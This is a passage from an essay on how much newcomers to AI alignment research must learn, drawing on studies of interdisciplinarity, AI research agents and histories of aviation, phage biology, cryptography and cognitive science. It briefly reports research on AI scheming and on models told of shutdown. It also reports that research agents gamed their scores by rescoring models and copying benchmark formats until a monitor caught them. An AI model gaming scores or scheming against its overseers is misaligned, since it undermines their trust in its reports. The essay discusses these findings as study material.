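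The two effects could cancel out. If a specialist publishes ten papers with 20 citations each, and a colleague who crosses disciplines publishes eight with 25 each, both have 200 citations. But the colleague is worse off when applying for a first job if the employer counts papers. Other studies in the review also associate too much interdisciplinarity with lower impact.

Vladova and colleagues also explain why interdisciplinary work is hard to publish. Reviewers expect a paper to meet their own discipline's standards, journals struggle to find reviewers who can assess every part of it, and interdisciplinary journals tend to have less prestige. This should matter less in alignment than in most of academia, because researchers can post their results on a forum or a preprint server. The time it takes to understand one's colleagues is harder to reduce. Someone who fine-tunes models and publishes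 at machine learning conferences may face neither problem, since that kind of alignment research stays within one discipline. The imagined philosopher would face both if she wanted to return to a philosophy department.

People who leave their discipline altogether may face a "pivot penalty", which Hill and colleagues described in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. The further a piece of work is from a researcher's earlier work, the lower its impact tends to be. On the face of it, this counts against recruiting mathematicians and economists who have never thought about AI safety.

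How far the penalty applies depends on what the recruit does. Bergemann and Morris have changed the object of their research but kept their methods, so they may not have moved far from their earlier work. A philosopher who retrains in mechanistic interpretability has moved a long way and can use little of what she has published. This is a good reason to prefer the Alignment Project's approach, where possible, to retraining specialists from scratch. A student with no earlier research has nothing to pivot from and faces only the ordinary work of learning.

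The penalty also compares a researcher's work in a new field with work closer to her usual one, so it doesn't show whether she should move. Suppose an economist's papers on auctions usually have an impact of 10 and her first paper on AI agents has an impact of 6. She may reasonably think the AI paper matters more if few people work on AI agents and thousands work on auctions. Citations are an awkward measure of impact here, because a paper for a small field is likely to get fewer of them however good it is, and a paper on a fashionable AI topic is likely to get more. To find out how much impact researchers lose by moving into alignment, somebody could follow the Alignment Project's grantees and compare which results other researchers later used from those who were new to the subject and those who weren't.

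### Ignoring what other fields already know

A field can also avoid these difficulties by not crossing disciplines, and critics accuse AI safety of doing so. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who train, find funding and publish within one small community, much of it in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In the article, academics in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with the usual conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer, an AI news outlet, had no obvious financial motive to make the field look bad, since its main funder also pays for a good deal of AI safety research.

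Safety researchers have some good reasons for not publishing in the usual academic venues. For years, most academics dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as fringe, so people who shared that concern had to build their own institutions. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest take about three months, a long time in a field that changes so quickly. Peer review in computer science has deteriorated too, with some overworked reviewers passing the job to ChatGPT. But not all the reasons are as good. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. A co-author from a university could fill that gap in their training.

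It is hard to tell from the complaint how often researchers rediscover existing work, because the critics in the article don't name a reinvented method. Missing citations aren't enough to show rediscovery, since a community may not have heard of a paper or may have good reason to think it is wrong, as with Weber's. Only someone who knew both literatures well could tell which.

Rediscovery doesn't always waste much time. If an engineer takes two weeks to reinvent a method that would have taken a week to find and understand, the field has lost a week, but he understands the method thoroughly. The loss is larger when specialists in an older field have already found that the method fails, because he may publish a result they would have known to distrust.

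The article's best example of this kind comes from research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people who control it. Critics have warned that this research could repeat the mistakes of a small group of scientists who tried to teach language to apes about fifty years ago, and who were so eager for a striking result that they read too much into what they saw. The warning doesn't show that the results on scheming are wrong, but it identifies inherited knowledge that is easy to miss, since nobody would look for it in a course on deep learning.

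A colleague's expertise from another field also takes little effort to use. Suppose a researcher reads 100 transcripts of a model's behaviour, knowing that the model had been told it would be shut down, and finds scheming in 12. A colleague who doesn't know what the model had been told reads the same transcripts and finds it in four. The difference may come from what the first reader expected to see. A psychologist would probably suggest using the second reader, even without knowing how a transformer works.

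The field doesn't make it easy for a psychologist with one useful objection to raise it. To become a full member of the AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers discuss their work, she would have to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on the related site LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. She is unlikely to go to that much trouble, but the team could send her its plan before running the experiment.

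## How the amount to be learned can fall

Dividing inherited knowledge among colleagues doesn't reduce the total to be learned. When a psychologist checks a team's plan, the team doesn't have to learn psychology because she already has. But the total can also shrink. A discovery sometimes makes old knowledge unnecessary, a good explanation shortens the time people need to learn something, and AI systems can now teach people or do some of the work for them.

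### Knowledge that stops mattering

Physics in the 1920s is the clearest case. Jones and another economist, Bruce Weinberg, later worked out how old 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine were when they did their prize-winning work (*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, 2011). The average age rose in all three fields. In physics, it was about 37 for work done before 1905 and about 50 for work done after 1985.

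The age at which physics laureates did their prizewinning work fell in the early twentieth century and then rose. Before 1905, 60 percent did it before they were 40. That share peaked at 78 percent in 1934 and fell to 19 percent by 2000. The share who did it by 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923 and then fell towards zero.

Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed his version of quantum mechanics in 1925, and Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prizewinning work at 25 and 26. At 21, Heisenberg had nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew little classical electromagnetism. His examiners evidently thought a physicist needed it, but he did some of the century's most important physics without knowing much of it.

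Jones and Weinberg looked for the same change in what physicists cited. They measured the age of the work cited by each year's 100 most-cited papers, compared with the rest of science and engineering. Physicists relied most on recent work in 1935. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that this suggests older physicists gained no advantage from knowing more of the past. Individual physicists also turned to newer work during their own careers, so young newcomers citing the little they had read would not fully explain the pattern.

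Part of the dip in age came from the rise of theory, whose share of the physics prizes peaked at 46 percent in 1933. Theorists did their prizewinning work more than four years younger than experimenters, on average. But the dip also appears within each group. Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have shown that a fall in the amount to be learned caused it, and the share of prizewinning work done by age 30 could have peaked at any time between 1905 and 1942.

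Quantum mechanics also required mathematics that most physicists did not know. Heisenberg had multiplied tables of numbers by a rule he found strange. Max Born, his 42-year-old professor, recognised the tables as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century. So the new theory made some of the field's existing knowledge less useful, but physicists had to learn more mathematics.

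Kuhn describes a change of paradigm as the reconstruction of a field from new fundamentals. He wrote that the people who begin one are almost always "either very young or very new to the field", since they have little commitment to its old rules. But someone new to a field can be an experienced scientist, such as a chemist who moves into biology at 45 after twenty years in chemistry. And most discoveries don't overturn a paradigm. K. Brad Wray, a philosopher of science, examined 22 years of bacteriology and found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of the significant discoveries. He thinks scientists first had to reach the centre of the research community, where they could get materials and support.

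Alignment has no paradigm of its own to overturn, but a revolution in a discipline it builds on could still reduce what newcomers must learn. Deep learning did this for some earlier work on AI. Until about 2012, a student of object recognition had to learn many hand-designed ways of describing edges and corners. That year, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, which learned its own descriptions, won a large image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for its best rival. In machine translation, statistical methods had already replaced most hand-written grammar, and neural networks then replaced much of the statistical work.

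Kuhn expects an old and a new paradigm to solve many of the same problems but never all of them, and that fits these cases fairly well. Researchers kept using older geometry to work out a camera's position from several photographs, and a better translation program doesn't explain how children learn to speak. Most of the knowledge that became unnecessary was about how to build a particular kind of system. A newcomer to alignment doesn't have to learn to write a grammar before she studies why a language model flatters its users, but she does have to learn how people train neural networks.

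### Results that expire

Alignment results may also become unnecessary to learn, because companies replace their models often and a finding about one model may be false of the next. The best evidence on whether findings carry over is indirect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce deception, flattery and other failures in small models. The gains persisted when the best methods were applied to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

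That counts against very quick expiry, but generations of models differ in more than size. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last when a model is trained extensively on other tasks. Benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's behaviour, may also go out of date before the remedies do, since Chen and colleagues warn that people must keep revising them because the old ones are easy for stronger models.

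Suppose a field publishes 300 results a year, and each year a third of the earlier results that still hold stop holding. After ten years researchers have published 3,000 results, but only about 880 still hold. If a newcomer could tell which ones, she would have less than a third of the literature to learn. Usually she can't, and she may take up topics that experienced researchers have left, as Nanda warns.

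Expiry also reduces only the smaller part of what newcomers must learn. Schreiber and Goldstein's findings about twelve particular models may interest nobody in five years, but their reasons for using a control and a second seed will still hold. Arrow's theorem and most of the other mathematics that alignment uses will not expire, so fast turnover mainly removes knowledge the field itself produced.

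### Research debt

Knowledge that stays necessary can still become easier to learn. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain that grows taller as researchers add stones to the top. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is a debt that earlier researchers left by not explaining their ideas properly, though people take pride in the climb and treat it as a measure of progress. *Distillation and research debt* (Lizka, 2022) gives poor exposition, undigested ideas and bad notation as examples of this debt.

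The debt grows because one person explains something once, while every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose each member of a group spends one day writing up their work and one day understanding each colleague's. In a group of 50, that takes each member 50 days. If everyone spent five days on the writing and so halved the reading time, it would take 29.5 days. In a group of five, the longer writing time would raise each member's total from five days to seven. The two approaches take the same time in a group of nine.

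Researchers in a very small field therefore have a sensible reason not to explain their work well. That reason disappears as the field grows, but by then nobody is in the habit of writing clear explanations. On this account, a young field can be harder for newcomers to enter than its small number of results would suggest, because researchers have written up those results only for the few colleagues who already understood them.

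Olah and Carter call the remedy distillation. A good explanation often changes the idea as well as the wording. In alignment, for example, researchers working on debate had to correct their definition of a stable argument. A good introduction written now can start from the corrected definition, so beginners don't have to learn the old one.

Few people do this work. Olah and Carter think many would like to, but distillers have no career path and get little credit, because other researchers don't count an explanation as a contribution. They helped set up the online journal Distill to change this. In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break, citing burnout among its volunteers, and it now calls the break indefinite. Interest in distillation has continued elsewhere. The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page calls for making research easier for newcomers, and Nanda's tutorials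 are also distillation, though they aren't called that.

Better explanations could save newcomers time, though they can't replace practice, such as debugging one's own experiments. If they cut a quarter from every stage, the philosopher in the earlier estimate would reach larger projects in 21 weeks instead of 28, and the mathematician in 12 instead of 16. They would help most with recent work. Linear algebra has had good textbooks for decades, but there is still no good textbook on singular learning theory for people who study neural networks.

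### Tabarrok's case against the burden

Maxwell Tabarrok, who blogs about economic progress, doubts that the burden of knowledge slows research much, though he grants that the idea is intuitive and fits the evidence. He is discussing the puzzle Jones set out to explain, why more researchers haven't brought faster productivity growth. A reply on the EA Forum, which its writer calls speculative, defends the burden-of-knowledge explanation against each of his objections.

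Tabarrok starts from the premise that knowledge often doesn't accumulate. Astronomers spent centuries adding small circles to Ptolemy's model, in which everything goes round the Earth, and learning to improve it took a lifetime. Once Copernicus had put the Sun in the middle, a person could improve the new model without knowing any of the old circles. According to the reply, science accumulates explanations, not models, and scientific knowledge is like files on a hard drive. Copernicus compressed one file, but scientists keep adding others, and some things in nature are too complicated to compress very far.

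Both of them could be right about alignment. A better theory of how networks learn could condense much of what people now pick up by trial and error. But a discovery is unlikely to make probability theory unnecessary, and one of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that students still begin with Newton a century after Einstein. The same reader thought that whoever replaces a model has to master it first to show why the new one is better. Heisenberg's exam suggests that people can replace a model despite gaps in their knowledge.

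His next premise is that people can buy knowledge in the form of tools. Someone who starts a software company doesn't need to know semiconductor physics because the laptop's makers do. Biologists use electron microscopes that they could never build. According to the reply, much of this is right, but if a new idea has to combine old ones, knowledge built into a tool isn't available to combine, and it is hard to improve something without understanding it.

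That limit matters a lot for alignment. For a beginner's experiments, using TransformerLens works as well as having the knowledge built into it. But alignment researchers are also trying to find out whether a model is safe to rely on, and a model is a tool that nobody fully understands. The reply distinguishes science as a way of getting things done from science as a way of understanding the world, and suggests that the burden is greater for understanding. Much of alignment is the second kind of work, even though its purpose is practical.

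Tabarrok's last premise is that decaying institutions explain the evidence equally well. If grant committees favour people they know and funders avoid risk, scientists will also get older and stay in narrower fields. This is a fair objection to evidence about ageing researchers, but it explains less of Jones's result on patents. Within the same country and the same years, teams were larger for inventions that built on more earlier work, and decay that affected everyone would not produce that difference. According to the reply, all the causes operate at once, and institutions deserve the most study because people can change them.

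Even if Tabarrok is right, his conclusion is about why whole economies don't grow faster. The burden could explain hardly any of the slowdown, and a student could still need years to reach the frontier of a subject.

### AI systems as teachers and workers

Unlike Tabarrok's laptop, a language model can explain semiconductor physics to its user, at least up to a point. In his 2025 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda wrote that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. He recommends that newcomers give a model the paper they are reading and then explain a technique back to it. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. He expected this advice to go out of date quickly.

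In a 2025 controlled experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI, alone or in pairs. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals. In Jones's terms, AI stood in for a teammate who knew another part of the circle.

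People may not learn much from a teammate of this kind. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 percent on a test of what they had understood, compared with 67 percent for the group without AI. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to keep up. Neither experiment studied alignment, so both are only weak evidence about it.

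Chen and colleagues, who work at or with Anthropic, tested how well AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do alignment research. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests that disguise a harmful purpose, and gave each to a team of five agents for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined several benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. For each of the ten problems, the best-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

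For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. For three of the problems, no human proposal both improved the scores and left the model's general abilities intact.

The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had one attempt and no chance to see a result, while the agents' top score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. A more surprising comparison doesn't have this weakness. Thirty teams of agents that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. This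 suggests that several years of experience added little to a well-specified search, though it doesn't show that human knowledge was useless, because every team had read the researchers' published work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-specified job. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. Agents running on the same Claude model had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, plus a budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

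The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty machines without help. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, most of the same faults appeared again.

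Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Several of the study's designers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. They plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

### Producing work and judging it

The agents were good at producing work in both studies, though the results seem to conflict. The studies differed in how people could tell whether the work was good.

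| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Reduce a known kind of misbehaviour | Answer an open research question |
| **How the agents learned whether they were succeeding** | A score after every attempt | Their own judgement and AI reviewers |
| **Who decided what counts as success** | Researchers, in advance | The original authors, afterwards |
| **Outcome** | Better than the best human proposal on all seven problems compared | Both papers rejected |

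Answers to the problems that Chen and colleagues set are easy to check, like answers to questions in NP, but the researchers first had to make them so by choosing several benchmarks for each problem. They found that training against only one benchmark gave improvements that didn't carry over to other tests. A newcomer who didn't know this might have used one benchmark and mistaken such improvements for success.

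She would also need to know what counts as cheating. The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they scored the same model again, hoping for a better score by chance, and in some they wrote training examples that copied a benchmark's format. An automated monitor caught them, but people had to decide what it should look for.

AI systems can help with judging too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked data. But they listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents revising the papers gave every complaint about the same weight, adding caveats when they should have started again. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or just reject everything.

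The philosopher from the imagined team now has an agent to write her code. She asks it whether a little safe advice can realign a misaligned model, and it produces a clear graph showing that the advice works. Rao and colleagues got the same result until they noticed that the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. An AI reviewer might list answer length as the fourteenth of twenty objections. She no longer needs 20 weeks of prerequisites to make the graph, but she needs a good part of them to know that this objection is the one that matters.

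For work of this kind, the burden of knowledge now limits people's ability to judge results more than their ability to produce them. In open-ended projects it still limits both, because producing a good paper requires many small judgements along the way. If the trend continues, premise 4 will need rewording, because a contributor will have to know enough to recognise a good result, whether or not she could have produced it.

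Newcomers who use agents may need to know less than before, but people have usually learned what is still needed by doing the work themselves. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study were weakest when they skipped that practice, and one skill that suffered was finding errors in code. A beginner who has an agent run every experiment could get her first result within a week, yet be no better at judging results by her tenth.

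Kirgis and colleagues' method could measure how much training people need to judge research. Researchers could mix AI agents' papers with strong human ones, hide who wrote them, and ask people with a month, a year and five years of training to rank them, with and without an AI reviewer's help. If people with a month of training and an AI reviewer ranked the papers much as those with five years did, the amount people must learn to judge research would have fallen too.

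## Whether applied fields that combine disciplines have had an easy early period

In both old and young fields, people can discard old knowledge, explain it better or hand it to a machine, so none of this shows whether youth itself helps newcomers in a field whose problems draw on several older disciplines. Kuhn's history doesn't show it either, because he left such fields out of his pattern. Powered flight, molecular biology, public-key cryptography and cognitive science all drew on older disciplines, and their histories record how much training the early contributors had and how soon they did useful work.

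### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, and neither had a high-school diploma. In May 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for its publications on flight and a list of other reading. That summer the brothers flew a kite with wings they could twist to make it roll. They kept running their business while they worked on flight, and on 17 December 1903, four and a half years after the letter, they made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine.

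Little of the existing theory was useful to the Wrights. Mathematicians had studied the motion of fluids since the eighteenth century, but Jean d'Alembert had proved in 1752 that a fluid without friction would put no drag on a body moving steadily through it. Air does produce drag, and nobody had yet fixed the theory to account for it. The Wrights learned more from people who had tried to fly. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, had published a table of the lift his curved wings produced at different angles.

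Engineers of the time calculated lift as

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

where *S* is the area of the wing in square feet, *V* is its speed in miles an hour and *C* comes from a table such as Lilienthal's. The constant *k* describes how hard moving air pushes on a flat plate, and the usual value was 0.005. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles an hour, with *C* at 0.5, the formula gives 300 pounds, enough to hold up a glider and its pilot. But the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected.

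That autumn they built a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and put small metal wings in it on a balance made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. The balance compared the lift on a wing with the push of the same air on flat plates, so they could find *C* without knowing *k*. In about two months they tested as many as 200 shapes. Lilienthal's table was roughly right for his own wings, but *k* was nearer 0.0033, which cuts the 300 pounds to 198. Long, narrow wings also lifted much better than the short, broad ones they had been using. They flew their next glider hundreds of times.

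The Wright brothers estimated that their whole project cost less than $1,000. Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian, had $50,000 from the War Department and an engine about four times as powerful as theirs. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

Aerodynamics soon became harder to enter. Between 1902 and 1906 Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowsky in Russia worked out how to calculate a wing's lift from the way air circulates around it. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, which explained much of the drag that d'Alembert's theory had failed to predict. American universities were teaching aeronautical engineering by 1914. A designer of fast aircraft in the 1940s needed much of this mathematics, as well as wind tunnels that few organisations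 could afford.

The problem of lifting a wing hardly changed in those decades, but fluid dynamics developed enough to solve it. This adds a condition to premise 2, that a field's problems determine what a newcomer has to learn. The knowledge must already exist and work, and the Wrights started before fluid dynamics, the most relevant older discipline, was of much use to them.

### Molecular biology

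Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist who had never studied chemistry. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit fly genetics from the most famous group in the subject. According to Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, he found the subject's jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time.

Delbrück then missed a seminar by a colleague, Emory Ellis, on bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask him about it. When a phage infects a bacterium, the cell bursts about half an hour later and releases a hundred or more new phages. On a dish covered with bacteria, each phage leaves a clear spot, so researchers can count phages by counting spots. Delbrück asked to join the work, and by 1939 he and Ellis had published methods that later phage research depended on.

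The same person, in the same building, found it hard to enter heredity research through fruit flies and easy through phages. Geneticists had been accumulating results and jargon about fruit flies for more than twenty-five years, whereas phage research had a few simple techniques. This is good evidence for the common view that newcomers to a young field have less to learn because the field has produced little.

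A famous early experiment shows how much a physicist could contribute with probability theory. Some bacteria survive an attack by phages, and their descendants are resistant. Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria wanted to know whether contact with phages makes a few bacteria resistant or whether resistance arises before contact, by chance mutation. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures from a few bacteria each, exposing them all to phages and comparing the numbers of survivors.

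If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, so cultures that average ten survivors will mostly have between four and sixteen. If mutation causes it, the number of survivors depends on when the mutation happens. A mutation in the last generation leaves one or two resistant cells, but one eight generations before the end leaves 256, so most cultures will have very few survivors and an occasional one will have hundreds. Delbrück sent Luria the full mathematical theory two weeks after hearing the idea. The counts varied far more than contact could explain, and their 1943 paper gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit through genes.

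Delbrück then made the field easier for others to join. Most researchers used viruses they had isolated themselves, so they couldn't compare results. In 1944 he negotiated a "phage treaty", in which they agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. From 1945 he taught a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. To pass the first course's admission test, applicants had to know how to multiply and divide large numbers, some calculus and how exponential functions behave, but no biology.

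Up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from biology. Many already had doctorates, and the eminent physicist Leo Szilard took the 1947 phage course. The course therefore gave trained researchers a short way into a new subject, but it is not evidence that someone without any scientific training could have done the same.

The drawback of the group's short way in was its neglect of biochemistry. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues published good chemical evidence that genes are made of DNA. Delbrück and Luria had known about the work well before that and had visited Avery. But Luria later said they weren't thinking in biochemical terms and were probably, half unconsciously, reacting against biochemistry. Phage researchers took DNA seriously only in 1952, after Alfred Hershey, one of their own, and Martha Chase showed that mostly DNA, and little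 protein, enters the infected cell. Hayes considers their experiment less rigorous than Avery's. So although a newcomer in 1945 could put off learning biochemistry, the field as a whole soon needed it.

There is far more to learn now. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* reports that the laboratory has 30 advanced courses, in subjects from cancer to bioinformatics. By 1969, when Delbrück won his Nobel Prize, Caltech's magazine was describing the phage course, once a convenient way in, as the "sine qua non".

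### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by sending a courier. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a computer science undergraduate at Berkeley, wondered whether two people could agree on a key while an enemy listened to everything they said. In *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, Merkle (2002) recalls that he had no particular background in cryptography and found the basic method within a few days.

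The first method in Merkle's *Project Proposal* for a computer security course is guessing, and he tells his teacher that he isn't joking. Suppose two clerks choose numbers at random from the same million. The first clerk picks 1,000, scrambles each with a function that is easy to apply but hard to undo, and sends the results. The second scrambles random numbers until a result matches one of those sent, which takes about 1,000 tries. Both clerks then have the same number and can use it as a key. An eavesdropper may have to scramble all million numbers to find it.

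Merkle's improved version uses puzzles and keeps the same ratio. If each clerk does *N* units of work, the eavesdropper has to do up to *N*². If *N* is a million and the computers do a million units a second, each clerk needs one second and the eavesdropper needs up to eleven and a half days.

It took Merkle much longer to get the idea accepted than to come up with it. The teacher suggested a project on data compression instead, and Merkle dropped the course. He submitted a paper to a leading computer science journal in 1975. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, he quotes the anonymous expert who rejected it because experience showed that sending key information openly was "extremely dangerous". The expert was right about every earlier system, so in this case knowing the older discipline made a new idea harder to see. The editor was also bothered that the paper cited no earlier work, but there was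 none to cite. The journal published it in 1978.

Whitfield Diffie, who had a mathematics degree but no doctorate, and Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, had meanwhile reached similar ideas. Merkle joined them for the summer of 1976, according to the Computer History Museum, and became Hellman's doctoral student. Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) made the subject famous. They proposed that everyone have a public key for receiving messages and a private one for reading them, but had no complete system that worked this way.

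Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who worked in computer science and mathematics at MIT, used old and fairly elementary mathematics to build the cryptosystem in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. For example, a receiver picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

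The private number, 7, works because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore find the private number. Real systems use products hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to split quickly. The remainders come out right because of a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century, which a good first course in number theory covers.

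Attacking such systems now takes much more mathematics. Hellman, looking back, notes that attacks have become far stronger since 1978 and that the best one against large keys is the number field sieve, which rests on graduate-level algebra. Designers need to know what attackers know, and sometimes more. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a system that the American standards agency was still considering for adoption. Their attack took about an hour on one processor core and used a theorem about geometric curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE for over ten years without noticing that the theorem applied.

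Good ideas in public-key cryptography became scarce early. Diffie wrote in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that the systems that still seemed practical and secure were all closely related, and that people looking for different ones had had little success. A student who joined the field in the late 1980s therefore had more to learn and fewer opportunities.

### Cognitive science

In the 1950s some psychologists, linguists and computer scientists began to treat thinking as a kind of computation. The psychologist George Miller dated the start of cognitive science to a meeting at MIT on 11 September 1956. He spoke about the limits of short-term memory, the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke about grammar, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic. They could contribute at once because they used methods from disciplines they already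 knew.

The founders of cognitive science hoped to create a single science of the mind, with its own theories, drawing on psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and anthropology. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) used four measures to test whether this had happened. They examined where contributors to the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, and used citations between journals to find which discipline it was closest to in 2000, 2007 and 2014. They also examined the subjects in which the field's university teachers had earned their doctorates and the courses required of cognitive science undergraduates in North America.

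"What happened to cognitive science?" (2019) concluded that the disciplines behind cognitive science had never become one coherent field. It found that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science's publications and that universities disagreed widely about what to teach.

Several cognitive scientists replied that this was the wrong test. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, thinks the field should include many approaches. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argue that the criteria misrepresent the field, which they describe as thriving. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, calls the announcement of the field's end premature. *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, another reply, says that the account of what happened may be accurate, but that the field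 is alive and didn't take the path its founders expected.

The critics and Núñez's team disagree mostly about whether the disciplines needed to unite, and less about whether they did. The second question matters more to newcomers. A psychologist can join the field easily, without learning much linguistics or philosophy, but a student who wants to learn cognitive science as a whole will find it hard because there is no agreed list of what to learn.

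Easy entry may also have helped keep the disciplines apart. In *Three Problems of Interdisciplinarity* (2022), Russell, a cognitive scientist, compares a typical collaboration to a Norwegian immigrant in America who puts an English word into a Norwegian sentence. One discipline supplies the grammar and the other a few loanwords, and usually only one of them benefits much. If most newcomers can publish as psychologists, few have a reason to learn how another discipline works. Núñez's measures show that psychology predominates, but not that easy entry is the cause.

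### Four conditions for easy entry

These histories suggest four things that might make a field easy to enter even if it inherits a lot:

1. Researchers can cut the problem down to a piece that needs little from the older disciplines.
2. Experiments are cheap.
3. It is easy to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.
4. Researchers may choose which problem to attack.

The table gives rough judgements for the four fields in their early years and for several kinds of alignment research.

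| | Small piece needing little | Cheap experiments | Success easy to recognise | Free choice of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powered flight, 1899–1903** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **Phage research, 1937–1953** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Public-key cryptography, 1974–1978** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Cognitive science, from 1956** | Yes, within one discipline | Mostly | Not for the union | Yes |
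| **Alignment: fine-tuning experiments** | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| **Alignment: mechanistic interpretability** | Yes | Yes, on small models | Partly | Mostly |
| **Alignment: theory of debate** | No | Yes | Proofs yes, usefulness no | Partly |
| **Alignment: singular learning theory** | No | Yes | Proofs yes, usefulness no | Mostly |
| **Alignment: combining people's preferences** | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
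| **Alignment: defending models against attackers** | Yes | Yes | Attacks yes, defences no | No |
| **Alignment: judging a whole system** | No | No | No | No |

Four cases can't show which of the conditions matters most, and two of the histories are ambiguous, but the cases show how each condition can help. Working on a small piece of a problem reduces the reading a beginner has to do before starting, however large the surrounding literature is. FEBS Network's *Thinking like a Scientist, Part five*, a post for young biologists, gives the example of the protein Opa1, which is the subject of 3,000 papers. Someone with a specific question about one of its mechanisms may need to read only a handful of them.

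Cheap experiments can also replace foresight that beginners lack. In 1901 there was no trained aerodynamicist to tell the Wrights that long, narrow wings lift better, so they found out by testing 200 wings. If each test had cost as much as one of Langley's flights, they would have needed to know far more before starting. Beginners in alignment can work this way on small models but not on the largest ones, which few organisations can afford to train.

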